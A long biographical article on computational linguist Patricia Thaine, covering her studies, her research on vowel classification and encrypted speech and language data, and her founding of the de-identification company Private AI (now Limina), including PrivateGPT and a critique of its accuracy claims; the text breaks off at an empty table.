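# Patricia Thaine: from computational linguistics research to leading Private AI

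## Studies, early jobs and scholarships

Patricia Thaine is a Canadian computational linguist and the co-founder and chair of Limina, a Toronto company that makes software for finding and removing personal details in text, recordings, images and documents. She started it with Pieter Luitjens in 2019 under the name Private AI and was its chief executive for years. Many biographies still give her that title, but *Private AI Welcomes Jonathan Niednagel as CEO* (Graciano, 2025) announced a new chief executive in August 2025. In April 2026 Thaine appeared as co-founder and chair on a health-technology podcast, HLTH's *How Limina Is Making Sensitive Health Data Safe for AI* (2026). She put a doctorate on hold to move from academic research into business.

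### Basic terms

Her field is natural language processing (NLP), which means getting computers to analyse or produce human language. Speech recognition and machine translation belong to it, and so do the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Thaine's corner of the field deals with personal information: data that identifies a person or that someone can link to one. Take an invented sentence from a clinic's files:

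> Florence Hill, of Wawa, has Huntington's disease.

De-identification means removing or replacing personal information so that nobody can easily link the data to a person. Here a program might replace the name with a neutral label or a made-up name. That alone does not protect the patient very well. Wawa is a small town in northern Ontario and Huntington's is a rare inherited disease, so a neighbour who read the shortened sentence could probably guess whom it describes. Identifying a person from de-identified data is called re-identification. The town and the diagnosis are quasi-identifiers, details that identify someone only in combination.

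Deciding how much to remove therefore takes judgement. Wegorzewska (2026) explains in *New software safeguards research participants' privacy* that "CEO" fits far too many people to identify anyone, and "a CEO in Missouri" still leaves a fairly long list, but the CEO of a particular company in St. Louis is easy to name. Deleting every such detail would be safe, but a researcher who wants to know where Huntington's patients live would then have no location data.

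This is harder in ordinary prose than in a spreadsheet, where names sit in a column marked "name". The older approach used regular expressions, fixed search patterns such as "sixteen digits in a row" for a credit card number. In *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning and NLP*, an interview for The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast, Thaine objected that real text has too many exceptions for anyone to write a pattern for each, such as misspellings, different date formats and errors made by speech transcription software. In the invented sentence, "Florence" could also mean the city, "Hill" a landform, and "Wawa" an American chain of convenience stores. A program has to use the surrounding words to tell which is meant, which makes this a task for NLP.

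Speech adds a further difficulty because deleting a name from a recording leaves the speaker's voice. In the abstract of her May 2019 talk (University of Toronto, *Lecture*, 2019), Thaine pointed out that people can reveal who they are through how they say or write something as well as through its content.

### From literature to linguistics in Montreal

Thaine is from Montreal and first studied liberal arts at John Abbott College, a CEGEP, the type of college Quebec students attend between high school and university. In Differential VC's *On the Record with Patricia Thaine, CEO at Private AI*, she told an investor in her company that the programme was among the most formative experiences of her life. The teachers had doctorates but did no research, and the subjects ranged from art history to anthropology.

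She went on to study English literature at Concordia University, but after a year began considering other subjects. International relations and philosophy did not hold her interest either, but linguistics did, because so much of it consists of finding patterns. Through it she discovered computational linguistics. She then took her first programming class, at McGill University, and changed her major, as she recounted in Datacast's *Privacy-Preserving NLP with Patricia Thaine*.

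Thaine earned a Bachelor of Arts in computer science and linguistics from McGill, according to The Org's *Patricia Thaine*, an entry in an online directory of companies and their staff. The entry also says she studied linguistics at the University of Toronto. This looks like a mistake, because Thaine's interview with Datacast places her undergraduate linguistics at McGill, and her later degree from Toronto is in computer science. She presumably received the bachelor's degree in 2013 or earlier, since she began graduate study that year.

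Her first research job was also at McGill, as a research assistant in the Language Development Lab, which studied how children learn different types of words and sentences. She probably started there around 2012, since USENIX's 2020 biography, *Patricia Thaine*, lists eight years of research and software experience and places the lab first among her workplaces. She also volunteered as a translator for the International Network of Street Papers.

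### Graduate school and language software in Toronto

Thaine arrived at the University of Toronto in 2013 for graduate work in computer science and finished her master's degree in 2015, according to the University of Toronto's *Alumna Patricia Thaine turns passion for finding patterns in language into career*. At their first interview, her future supervisor described projects she might join, including deciphering lost languages, and she accepted the offer at once because she had always wanted to do that. Her research then moved towards writing systems, particularly ways of matching the characters of an unknown script with sounds. During these years she also met Luitjens, who took a Master of Engineering at Toronto in 2015.

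She worked in the university's Computational Linguistics Lab, was a teaching assistant, and wrote software for the linguistics department. Two pieces of that software concerned Indigenous languages, and the evidence for one is much better than for the other.

The well-documented project is Baadwewedamojig, a website of stories in Ojibwe, also called Anishinaabemowin. Alan Corbiere of M'Chigeeng First Nation in Ontario led it, working with students from a 2012 course on language revitalisation that the linguist Alana Johns taught at Toronto. *Undergraduate linguistics students partner with Language Activists in M'Chigeeng*, a University of Toronto Linguistics post from July 2014, names Thaine as the computing graduate student in the group, which supplied expertise in computing and in transliterating historic Ojibwe texts into the spelling that readers use today. Visitors to the site could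 read the stories or listen to them, and The Org adds that a native speaker had recorded them line by line. The recordings mattered because people have passed the language on mainly by speaking it, which is one reason it is vulnerable, as Luke (2014) explained in *Linguistics students help to create a website to share Ojibwe stories*. Johns warned in the same article that a language can vanish in a single generation.

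Only The Org reports the other piece of work, a program that converted an Inuktitut dictionary from LaTeX, a typesetting system common among scientists, into a Word document. The claim is plausible because Thaine had already worked with Johns's students, and Johns co-wrote a dictionary of word endings in one Inuktitut dialect, which she discussed in an interview with the University of Toronto. But nothing connects Thaine by name with that book, and the program may have been for a different dictionary.

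### The doctorate and the Public Health Agency

Thaine stayed at Toronto for a doctorate. "I started a PhD in order to do a startup," she told the podcast host Brett in *From Cryptography to Compliance*. She had wanted to found a company since her master's, but she had no plans for a privacy company when she began the doctorate.

Thaine started in acoustic forensics, the attempt to identify speakers from recordings and infer things about them, such as their level of education. Speech recognition systems work better when engineers tune them to particular groups of speakers, and for that they need to know which group a speaker belongs to. Thaine found that a lack of privacy protection was both hurting speakers and holding up research. Anyone who collects such recordings ends up holding a great deal of sensitive information about the speakers, and engineers often cannot get the recordings because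 they are so sensitive.

Her supervisor mentioned homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. Organisations commonly encrypt documents while they store or send them, but they have to decrypt a document to run an ordinary language model on it, and whoever runs the model can then read it. Thaine began to look for ways to combine homomorphic encryption with language and speech processing, and "privacy-preserving natural language processing" became the topic of her doctoral research.

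Thaine does not name the supervisor in these interviews, but her publications suggest it was Gerald Penn, a computer scientist at Toronto who works on language and speech. Her page on the computer science department's website, *Patricia Thaine*, lists fourteen selected academic publications from 2015 to 2021, and Penn co-wrote twelve of them.

In 2017, while a doctoral student, Thaine took a job as a technology officer at the Public Health Agency of Canada. The agency runs the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, one of several systems that search the internet for early signs of disease outbreaks, a practice usually called *event-based surveillance*. *Artificial intelligence and extracting information from various media sources* explains that such systems draw on social media, news reports and reports from health organisations, and use NLP to extract usable facts from the text.

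Thaine's project brought together the network's staff and the National Research Council, a federal research body, to follow outbreaks in real time through newswire stories. Her part was to have a computer extract the places in each story and work out their latitude and longitude. The Org gives the example of "Paris", which may be the French capital or a town in Ontario. A program must first recognise that a word is a place name, then choose between the places that share it, usually using nearby clues. If the story also mentions Brantford, a city close to the Ontario town, "Paris" probably refers to that town. She also worked on times and events, which pose similar problems, since a story from Tuesday may describe cases from the month before.

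De-identification software also needs the first of those steps, spotting the place name, but uses it to hide the location rather than to pin it down. Several of Thaine's biographies confirm that she worked for the agency, but only the directory entry describes her duties. Its dates are also a little imprecise, as it lists her as leaving in 2018 to co-found Private AI, a year before the company was founded.

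### Scholarships

Four scholarships helped to pay for her graduate study. The dates and reasons below are the ones Thaine gives.

| Scholarship | Dates | What it rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario Graduate Scholarship | 2016–2017 | Excellence in research and academic performance |
| Beatrice "Trixie" Worsley Graduate Scholarship in Computer Science | November 2017 | No reason given |
| NSERC Postgraduate Scholarship (doctoral) | 2017–2020 | Excellence in research and academic performance |
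| RBC Graduate Fellowship | 2019–2021 | Excellence in research and interest in commercialisation |

NSERC is the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, the federal agency that funds much of Canada's university science. RBC is the Royal Bank of Canada. The Worsley scholarship is named after one of the country's first computer scientists, who worked at Toronto in the early days of its computing centre.

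Together, the awards cover 2016 to 2021 without a gap. The bank's fellowship differed from the others because the bank looked for commercial interest alongside research. It began in the year Thaine co-founded Private AI, and it suited her well because she had entered the doctorate with a company in mind.

In 2020 Thaine was also a Postgraduate Affiliate of the Vector Institute, a non-profit centre for artificial intelligence in Toronto that works in partnership with the university. She had given a talk there in 2018 and was an alumna by February 2022. Thaine and Luitjens later found the institute most useful for the people they met through it.

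### Status of the doctorate

Thaine does not appear to have completed her doctorate. Her university page lists her as a "Ph.D. Candidate (on leave)". At a North American university, a candidate has normally met the preliminary requirements but still has to finish and defend a thesis.

It is less clear when the leave began. Thaine told Brett that she put the PhD on hold to start Private AI, which would suggest 2019. Yet in a 2020 biography, USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, still described her as a PhD candidate and mentioned no leave. Her RBC fellowship ran into 2021, and she and Penn published a paper that year. A speaker's biography from the University of Washington (2022), dated February, lists her as "on leave". All of this would fit a formal leave that began between 2020 and early 2022, with the company taking up more and more of her time before then. She also kept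 some academic ties, helping to organise a research workshop on privacy in NLP in 2021 and 2022.

Later sources show no change. The speaker biography in the Vector Institute's *Patricia Thaine* mentions an honour from 2024 and still lists her as on leave. The newest entry on her own page dates from February 2024, and the page still lists her as chief executive, so it does not cover the years since. The HLTH biography of April 2026 does not mention a doctorate.

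Thaine does not appear among the current or former doctoral students in Penn's *Students and Co-authors*. But she is also missing from the former master's students and the co-authors, although she and Penn share a dozen publications. The list is plainly incomplete, so her absence proves very little about whether she finished her doctorate. Her last confirmed status is doctoral candidate on leave, in 2024 or shortly after, and her highest completed degree is her 2015 master's.

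## Research on writing systems and encrypted language data

Thaine published on two subjects, first undeciphered writing and then the privacy of language data, nearly always with Penn. Penn had worked on problems similar to decipherment for years. Penn's *Publications* page includes a 2006 paper on classifying writing systems by statistics and a 2010 paper on breaking ciphers that replace each letter with another. The first joint item on Thaine's list is a 2015 poster called *Writing Systems*.

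### Telling vowels from consonants in an unknown script

Someone studying a text in an unknown alphabet can count and compare the letters without knowing how they sounded. A useful early step is to work out which are vowels. Thaine and Penn showed in *Vowel and Consonant Classification through Spectral Decomposition* (2017) that a short calculation on the text alone does this almost perfectly, with no training on other languages and no settings to tune.

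The calculation uses each letter's neighbours. In English, the letters that fit between "c" and "t" are mostly vowels (cat, cot, cut), and consonants have typical neighbours of their own. For every letter in the text, the program records what comes immediately before and after it, counting a space as a neighbour. Linguists call such a pair, with a gap between them, a p-frame. Thaine and Penn's example, "the fat cat", gives seven different frames. Below, "#" is a space and "?" is the gap.

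| Frame | Letters that fill the gap |
|---|---|
| #?a | f, c |
| #?h | t |
| a?# | t |
| c?t | a |
| f?t | a |
| h?# | e |
| t?e | h |

The program stores this as a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each letter and a column for each frame. A 1 means the letter occurs in that frame at least once, so the row for "a" has a 1 under "c?t" and "f?t" and a 0 everywhere else. Even in this example, "f" and "c" share a frame. Over a long text, vowels and consonants have clearly different patterns of frames.

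Thaine and Penn then apply singular value decomposition, a standard technique that breaks a table of numbers into simpler patterns and ranks them by how much of the table each one accounts for. Each pattern assigns a number to every letter, and Thaine and Penn use the top two patterns. The first mainly tracks how common a letter is, and the second tracks how many frames it shares with other letters. They found that the sign of the second number alone separates the vowels from the consonants.

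The signs do not show which group is the vowels, so the program assumes that the most frequent letter is a vowel, as "e" is in English. This was true of every alphabet they tried except Vietnamese, whose most frequent letter is "n", mainly because they counted accented vowels such as "ò" and "ô" as separate letters. They still report 99% for Vietnamese, which would be impossible with the labels swapped, so they presumably corrected the labels by hand.

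Thaine and Penn tested their method on 26 writing systems, counting older stages of a language separately: Abkhaz, Afrikaans, Czech, Danish, Dutch, Old, Middle and Modern English, Finnish, French, German, Ancient and Modern Greek, Hawaiian, Hungarian, Inuktitut, Italian, Latin, Maltese, Portuguese, Russian, Serbian, Spanish, Swedish, Tagalog and Vietnamese. The texts came from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and the BBC World Service. On average, the method correctly classified 97.45% of letters as vowels or consonants, against 94.34% for an algorithm that B. V. Sukhotin published in 1962. Accuracy was lowest for French, at 89%, because the program classified a few rare vowels, such as "œ" and "ù", as consonants. Thaine and Penn had removed ambiguous letters such as the English "y" beforehand, which requires being able to read the script.

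In an earlier study in 2013, Kim and Snyder reported a higher accuracy of 98.85% across 503 alphabets, but they counted every occurrence of a letter instead of counting each letter once. A few letters make up most of any text, so a program can score well this way while getting many of the rare ones wrong. By the same measure, Thaine and Penn's method reached 99.39%. Thaine and Penn also objected that Kim and Snyder's samples all came from the Bible, often the same verses in translation, which is more help than a decipherer could expect. They could not rerun Kim and Snyder's method, so nobody has compared the two directly.

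Thaine and Penn acknowledged that Goldsmith and Xanthos had found essentially the same method in 2009, for phonetic transcriptions, and had tried it only on Finnish. The 2017 paper tested the method much more broadly and used a better choice of context, since accuracy fell to 89.06% when pairs of adjacent letters replaced p-frames. One of the paper's tables is weaker evidence than it appears. For 15 writing systems, Thaine and Penn multiplied each letter's two numbers and added the products separately for vowels and consonants. The two totals matched to twelve decimal places, apart from the sign. However, the decomposition makes all the products add up to zero, so any division of the alphabet into two groups would match just as well.

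Thaine and Penn then used the method to recognise *abjads*, scripts such as Arabic and Hebrew that normally write only the consonants. A program that looks for vowels in an abjad mislabels some consonants as vowels, and a noticeable share of words contain none of these letters. The share was 3.75% in Arabic and 1.97% in Aramaic, but below 1% in all the true alphabets. Maltese is a good check because it is related to Arabic but written in an alphabet with vowels, and the test classified its script as an alphabet. English with its vowels deleted was harder to identify this way, although a second test, which compared the contexts in which letters appear, classified it as an abjad.

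The method needs about 4,000 words of running text, or 500 different words, and less than that survives for many undeciphered scripts. It also does not identify the sound of any letter. Thaine and Penn intended it as a first step for other methods that try to do so.

### From voices to encrypted data

In 2016 Thaine and Penn contributed a survey of acoustic forensics to an Interpol symposium in Lyon. Her work in that field led her to homomorphic encryption.

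Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on encrypted numbers without seeing the originals. Zhang, Gong and Yu (2019), in *Encrypted Speech Recognition Using Deep Polynomial Networks*, explain it with a toy scheme that encrypts a number by multiplying it by 10, so 1 and 2 become 10 and 20. Someone without the key can add these to get 30, which the owner divides by 10 to get 3. The scheme fails for multiplication because 10 × 20 is 200, which decrypts to 20 instead of 2. Schemes that can handle both operations are far more complicated, and they add randomness so that the same number encrypts differently each time.

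Most of a neural network's computation is addition and multiplication. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results, which a server can do with encrypted inputs. The layer then applies an *activation function* to each sum, and this step is harder to do on encrypted data. One common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, but the server cannot determine whether an encrypted number is negative. Another, the sigmoid, is 1/(1 + e^−z), which requires an exponential and a division. No finite number of additions and multiplications can compute either function exactly.

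Other researchers had dealt with this by substituting polynomials, which use only addition and multiplication. CryptoNets, a 2016 system by Ran Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, squared the number instead of applying ReLU and still recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. For the sigmoid, Zhang and colleagues give the approximation 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48. This is close to the true value at z = 1 (0.729 instead of 0.731) but far off at z = 4 (0.17 instead of 0.98). Higher-degree polynomials can stay accurate over a wider range, but they make the encrypted messages larger and the computation slower.

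### A lookup table for encrypted numbers

Thaine, Penn and the cryptographer Sergey Gorbunov presented *Efficient Evaluation of Activation Functions over Encrypted Data* at a security workshop in San Francisco in 2019. The paper proposes looking up a function's output in a table instead of computing it on the encrypted input. The server fills the table in advance for every input it might receive, within a fixed range and at a fixed precision. It then has to pick the right entry without learning the input.

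Their example has an encrypted input of 4 and possible inputs from 1 to 8. The table below shows the numbers as they would look decrypted, though the server handles them only while encrypted. Numbers that shift off the right-hand end come back on the left.

| Step | f(1) | f(2) | f(3) | f(4) | f(5) | f(6) | f(7) | f(8) | spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0, 1, 2 … 8 from the input | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
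| Shift a copy by one place and multiply | −16 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Shift by two and multiply | −96 | 144 | −96 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Shift by four and multiply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 576 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by a correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtraction leaves a zero in exactly one place. After the three rounds of shifting, every place holds the product of eight of the nine original numbers. That product is zero wherever the eight include the zero, so only one place is nonzero, and the layout puts it under f(4).

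The surviving number is 576, which the server must turn into 1. It cannot divide, but it can multiply instead, because arithmetic in these encryption schemes wraps around at a fixed number, as a clock does at twelve. In the example that number is 65,537. Multiplying 576 by 14,450 gives 8,323,200, which is one more than a multiple of 65,537 and therefore counts as 1. The product that might survive in each place is always the same, so the server can prepare the corrections ahead of time. It then multiplies the row by the stored values f(1) to f(8) and adds the results, which leaves f(4), still encrypted. The procedure takes five multiplications for eight possible inputs, and one more each time the number of inputs doubles.

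The drawback is that an input between two table entries must be rounded to one of them. Thaine and colleagues tested the effect on a network that compresses and reconstructs images of handwritten digits. Over ten rounds of training, its sigmoid received about 549 million different values, which rounding reduced to 52 or 6, depending on the precision. Reconstruction error was lowest when they kept one decimal place. A table of 65 entries was enough for the sigmoid.

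Speed was a bigger obstacle. The running time on a laptop processor grew in proportion to the size of the table, and the paper's chart, which stops at 129 entries, has a time axis that runs to 250 seconds. A network like this one applies its activation functions hundreds of times per image, so the method was much too slow for everyday use. Thaine and colleagues concluded that encrypted machine learning was more a problem of numerical analysis (the study of how to calculate accurately with approximate numbers) than of machine learning.

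### Speech features from encrypted sound

Later in 2019, Thaine and Penn addressed the same difficulty in speech. Their paper, *Extracting Mel-Frequency and Bark-Frequency Cepstral Coefficients from Encrypted Signals*, described how to compute cepstral coefficients without decrypting anything along the way. Speech recognition programs have traditionally started from these coefficients, a small set of numbers that summarise the sound in each short slice of a recording. To get them, a program measures how much energy the slice has at each frequency, groups the frequencies roughly as the human ear does, takes logarithms and applies one more transformation. The coefficients are called "mel" or "Bark" depending on which model of hearing the grouping follows.

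The frequency measurement is a Fourier transform, which multiplies the signal by sines and cosines and adds up the products. In *Part 2*, a Private AI blog post about the code, Thaine explained that the server can calculate the sines and cosines beforehand and leave them unencrypted because they do not depend on what anyone said. The encryption works on whole numbers, so each value has to be scaled up and rounded. At two decimal places, for example, 0.7071 becomes 71. Logarithms are harder to encrypt because, like activation functions, they are not polynomials. Thaine and Penn introduced an approximation for them that works over any interval where the logarithm is defined and bounded.

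On a laptop, the Fourier transforms for 100 slices took 46.5 seconds. If the settings in the post are in milliseconds, as is usual, 100 slices cover about one second of speech, so the first stage alone took more than forty times as long as the speech itself. Thaine pointed out, however, that the work can be split across many processors. To see how much rounding speech recognition could tolerate, she and Penn measured word error rates, the usual score for transcripts, on TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded sentences.

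Zhang and colleagues got much better speeds in the same year by encrypting less. In their system, the user's device extracts the speech features and later assembles the words, and only the large neural network in between runs on encrypted data. On recordings for Microsoft's Cortana assistant, the average time per utterance rose from 177 to 373 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a voice assistant, and the word error rate rose from 13.4% to 15.5%. Thaine and Penn had worked on encrypting one of the steps that Zhang and colleagues left on the device, as a start towards keeping speech recognition encrypted from beginning to end.

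In 2019, Thaine and Penn also presented a paper at Stanford on privacy-preserving character language models, which predict text one letter at a time.

### Packing word embeddings into whole numbers

In their last listed research paper together, *The Chinese Remainder Theorem for Compact, Task-Precise, Efficient and Secure Word Embeddings* (2021), Thaine and Penn compressed word embeddings into integers. Word embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent words in many language programs. These numbers are usually decimals, which take up space and are poorly suited to homomorphic encryption.

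The theorem is an old result about division. For example, 23 is the only positive number below 105 (3 × 5 × 7) that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, 3 when divided by 5, and 2 when divided by 7. The list 2, 3, 2 can therefore be stored as the number 23, and anyone who knows the three divisors can recover the list.

Adding two packed numbers adds their lists entry by entry, as long as each sum is smaller than its divisor. For example, 23 packs the list 2, 3, 2 and 66 packs 0, 1, 3. Their sum is 89, whose remainders 2, 4 and 5 are the correct sums. Adding 1 to 23 should raise all three entries by 1, but 24 has remainders 0, 4 and 3. The first entry goes back to 0 because a remainder on division by 3 can never reach 3, so the designer has to choose divisors large enough to prevent this. Programs often add embeddings together, for instance to represent a phrase by the sum of its words'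 embeddings.

The method made addition up to 48.27% faster and shrank GloVe, a widely used library of embeddings, by up to 25.86%, according to the paper's abstract. It requires decimals to lose some precision, so Thaine and Penn tested the effect on judging how closely related the meanings of short texts are and on deciding whether an opinion about a particular thing is positive or negative. The gains are modest, but the lower precision made almost no difference to the results on either task.

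### Four kinds of privacy, a patent and a workshop

Encrypting a user's data solves only part of the privacy problem. In a 2019 poster, *Perfectly Privacy-Preserving AI*, and in several later talks, Thaine asked what a complete solution would require. Her slides with Gorbunov and Penn list four things to protect: the training data, the input, the output and the model's weights (the numbers it has learned).

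A hospital might send recordings of patients to a company whose model looks for signs of dementia. Input privacy means the company cannot listen to the recordings, and output privacy means it does not learn the diagnoses. Training data privacy means nobody can use the model to find out about the people whose voices were used to train it. Model weight privacy protects the company by preventing the hospital from copying the model. Running the model on the hospital's own computers would keep the recordings and diagnoses private but give the hospital the weights.

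The slides present homomorphic encryption as the way to achieve this. Thaine and colleagues also considered secure two-party computation, in which the hospital and the company would calculate the answer jointly without showing each other their data. They noted that this can require a lot of communication, and that the hospital's computers might be too weak or offline. Homomorphic encryption clearly protects the input and output, but it protects the training data less, because a model's answers can reveal something about its training examples even if every message is encrypted. Differential privacy addresses that leak by adding carefully measured random noise. In January 2019, Thaine wrote a blog post on its use in NLP.

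Thaine and Penn also hold a 2022 US patent, *Secure word search* (No. 11,461,551). Their 2020 paper *Reasoning about unstructured data de-identification*, published in a data protection journal, is closer to the de-identification software that Private AI went on to sell.

Thaine lists herself as a co-organiser of four PrivateNLP workshops on privacy in natural language processing, two in 2020 and one each in 2021 and 2022, all attached to larger conferences. She also co-edited the proceedings of the fifth, in 2024. In 2023 she and four others prepared a tutorial for a European NLP conference. It introduced homomorphic encryption, differential privacy and federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending in their raw data.

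### Encrypted language processing in 2025 and 2026

Speech researchers were slow to adopt homomorphic encryption. In *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Feng, Hebbar and colleagues (2023) called it frequently impractical and found no paper that applied it to speech recognition. They had overlooked work by Zhang and colleagues and by Thaine and Penn, but they were probably right that such work was rare because speech recognition already needs a lot of computing power and encryption multiplies the amount required.

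Nguyen, Lesage and colleagues (2025) have since taken this work further in *Quantized Approximate Signal Processing (QASP)*. They built a system that takes encrypted raw sound, computes the mel features and several alternatives, and classifies the recording without decrypting it. They used it to identify a speaker's gender and to tell vocal exercises apart. Like Thaine's 2019 method, their software relies on lookup tables of whole numbers.

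The 2025 paper describes its system as the first to run homomorphic encryption on raw audio. In a 2026 conference version, Nguyen, Lesage and colleagues narrowed this to the first "fully secure pipeline", a claim that is easier to defend. The 2025 paper groups Thaine and Penn with researchers who computed the speech features unencrypted on the user's device. However, Thaine and Penn reported extracting the features from an encrypted signal, and Thaine's published code encrypts the recording before the Fourier transform. They did not have an encrypted classifier to process those features.

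Computing on encrypted speech is still severely limited. The software that Nguyen and colleagues used limits intermediate values to 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values, and rounding to fit causes most of the error. They wrote in 2025 that demonstrations of homomorphic encryption were still restricted to linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks. Sorting short recordings into a few categories is possible within these limits. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, starts from the same kind of mel features that Nguyen and colleagues can now compute in encrypted form, but the network that turns those features into words is far larger than anything they ran, and large language models are larger still.

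## Founding and leading Private AI, now Limina

Thaine's first attempt at a company grew out of her work on encrypted language data. In 2017 she "spun out version 1.0 of Private AI", as she put it in *From Research to Revenue*, to combine homomorphic encryption with NLP and search encrypted documents by meaning. Searching by meaning for "layoffs" would find a memo that mentions only "redundancies", which an ordinary search misses. Encryption would let a bank store and search its memos on another company's servers without that company being able to read them. Thaine and Penn's patent on secure word search probably comes from this work.

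She tested an early version that year at the Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for science and technology start-ups at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. A couple of financial institutions were interested, according to BetaKit's *Private AI secures $10.7 million CAD to protect personal data*, but Thaine decided the idea would not scale as far as she wanted. It is unclear whether she meant the market or the computing, but her 2019 measurements suggest that speed would have been a serious problem either way.

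About another year of research followed. While experimenting with browser extensions and apps, the founders noticed how easily most software could leak personal data and how hard it was for developers to prevent this, according to the company's seed funding announcement (Private AI, 2021). To comply with data protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR, a company must know what personal information it holds. Thaine said in TechFinitive's *Patricia Thaine, Private AI* that companies could not meet even this basic requirement for the 80–90% of their data that is unstructured, such as free text, recordings and images.

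So the company began selling software that finds and removes personal information. This also avoided the problem Thaine had researched, because a customer that runs the model on its own computers does not need to encrypt its data before sending it to the model.

Thaine and Luitjens started this second version in 2019. Penn, the third founder, was chief science officer but had left that post by late 2022. BetaKit dates the company's beginnings to 2017, which includes the abandoned version, while the company uses 2019. The first customer came by luck in October 2020. Someone Thaine had been talking to had a friend who urgently needed to solve this problem for a client. The founders then returned to the Creative Destruction Lab and completed the programme in 2021. Through it they met some of their early users and a future board member.

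### What Luitjens brought

Luitjens became chief technology officer. He had studied physics, mathematics and engineering at the University of Western Australia before his master's in Toronto, and The Org's *Pieter Luitjens* also lists work on industrial control systems and speech recognition. His most relevant job was at Mercedes-Benz. USENIX's biography, *Pieter Luitjens*, credits him with the first deep learning algorithms for recognising traffic signs to be used in a leading manufacturer's cars.

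Luitjens specialises in making models run on limited hardware, such as the on-board computer of a car that has to recognise a sign in a fraction of a second. Private AI needed that skill because it could not choose its customers' machines. In a white paper, Private AI (2023) claimed that its optimised models ran 25 times faster than open-source reference models. One version runs on ordinary processors, and another uses graphics chips for large volumes or live data.

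### From document to de-identified text

The customer installs the software as a *container*, a package that includes everything the program needs to run. The customer's other programs then send it text, PDFs, images or audio. Speech and scanned pages must be converted to text, which can introduce errors before the search for personal information starts.

A model then decides from the surrounding words whether each word is personal and, if so, what kind of information it is. The white paper lists more than 50 kinds in 52 languages. They range from names and card numbers to quasi-identifiers such as occupations and medical conditions, and an earlier list even included zodiac signs. An invented sentence from a call centre shows why fixed search patterns are not enough:

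> June told Paris on 3 June that her card starts 4567, then 1325.

A pattern that matches months marks both Junes as dates, although the first is a person. A list of cities marks "Paris" as a place, and only the word "told" shows that it is someone's name. A pattern for sixteen digits in a row misses the card number because June reads it out in blocks of four. The engineer could search for any four digits instead, but that would also remove every year from the company's records.

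Once the model has labelled the words, the customer can choose what happens to them.

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete | told on that her card starts, then. |
| Mask | NAME-1 told NAME-2 on DATE-1 that her card starts CARD-1, then CARD-2. |
| Replace | Maria told Owen on 9 August that her card starts 8210, then 6634. |

Deleting personal information leaves text that is hard to use. Masking it with labels keeps the sentence structure, but a real name the model misses stands out among the labels. Replacing it with invented details makes a missed name much harder to spot. It also gives more natural text for training other models, though anyone who later counts customers by city would be counting invented cities.

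All of this happens on the customer's machines, and Private AI never receives the data. With Amazon's Comprehend and Google's DLP, two rival cloud services, customers have to send their text to the provider. Private AI has little advantage in this respect over Microsoft's Presidio, a free open-source tool that customers can also run themselves.

### PrivateGPT

ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so whatever an employee types into it leaves the company. Thaine said in IT Business' *Private AI says its new offering allows firms to safely leverage ChatGPT* that development of PrivateGPT began in mid-March 2023, after it became clear that most organisations were blocking the chatbot. On 20 March a bug exposed some ChatGPT users' names, email addresses and partial card details to other users. Private AI launched PrivateGPT on 1 May with a free demonstration (Private AI, *Introducing PrivateGPT*,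 2023), but would not tell IT Business what a subscription would cost or when one might be available.

Suppose a clinic's receptionist uses PrivateGPT to request a letter reminding Florence Hill of her appointment in Wawa on 3 June. PrivateGPT replaces the details with labels before sending the request to ChatGPT, so OpenAI receives only a request for a letter reminding NAME-1 of an appointment in PLACE-1 on DATE-1. ChatGPT writes the letter with the labels in it, and PrivateGPT puts the real details back before the receptionist sees it.

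This works well when the details do not affect the answer. If the receptionist asks which hotels are near the clinic, the prompt has to include the clinic's location, Wawa, so users can switch off the protection for places or any other kind of information. The rest of the prompt still goes to OpenAI, including any personal information the model does not detect.

Thaine planned versions of PrivateGPT for other companies' language models, and said in September 2023 that it would soon remove confidential business information too. In February 2025 Private AI (2025) announced an integration with NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit for controlling the inputs and outputs of language models. An unrelated open-source program, also named PrivateGPT, appeared at about the same time as Private AI's. Vice's *Worried About Sending Your Data to a Chatbot* describes it as a chatbot that runs entirely on the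 user's computer and answers questions about their documents.

### How accurate is it?

Any name that this kind of software misses is leaked, so its most important measure is *recall*, the share of personal information it finds. Limina's *What Japan's Enterprises Know About AI* (2026) claims "99.5%+ detection accuracy" for the company's software, against 60–70% for Comprehend, Google DLP and Presidio. If these figures are recall, Limina misses at most 50 of every 10,000 identifiers, and the others miss 3,000 to 4,000.

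Limina's profile on the software review site G2 has a much weaker claim, "less than half the error rate" of the same three tools. If those tools miss 3,000 identifiers, Limina could miss 1,499 and the claim would still be true. Product Hunt's *Limina* page has both claims in one sentence, and on TrustRadius the 99.5% figure applies only to physicians' conversations.

According to a footnote on its website, Private AI calculated the 99.5% figure from the number of personal words missed divided by the total number of words in an internal test of 268,000 words. The figure is therefore probably not recall, which measures the share of personal words found. Most words in any text are not personal, so dividing by all words makes the result look far better. If one word in twenty was personal, a program that found nothing would score 95%. The test would have contained 13,400 personal words, and with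 an error rate of 0.5% the software could have missed 1,340 of them, or a tenth.

Limina does not define the figure in its 2026 press release. If it still uses the old definition, and the 60–70% for its rivals is recall, it is comparing two different measures. Private AI acknowledged in *How to Properly Benchmark PII Detection Solutions* (2025) that dividing by all words "hides the true performance of the model" and recommended dividing by the personal information in the text.

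Thaine (2025) reported results on that better basis in *The Specialization Gap*. Private AI's software missed 0.2% to 7% of personal information, depending on the type of text, while the general tools missed 13.8% to 46.5%. The test used about 45,000 words of English that people had labelled and then checked at least three times. It compared only the kinds of information that both tools in a pair could detect.

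| Basis | Limina misses, per 10,000 | General tools miss, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
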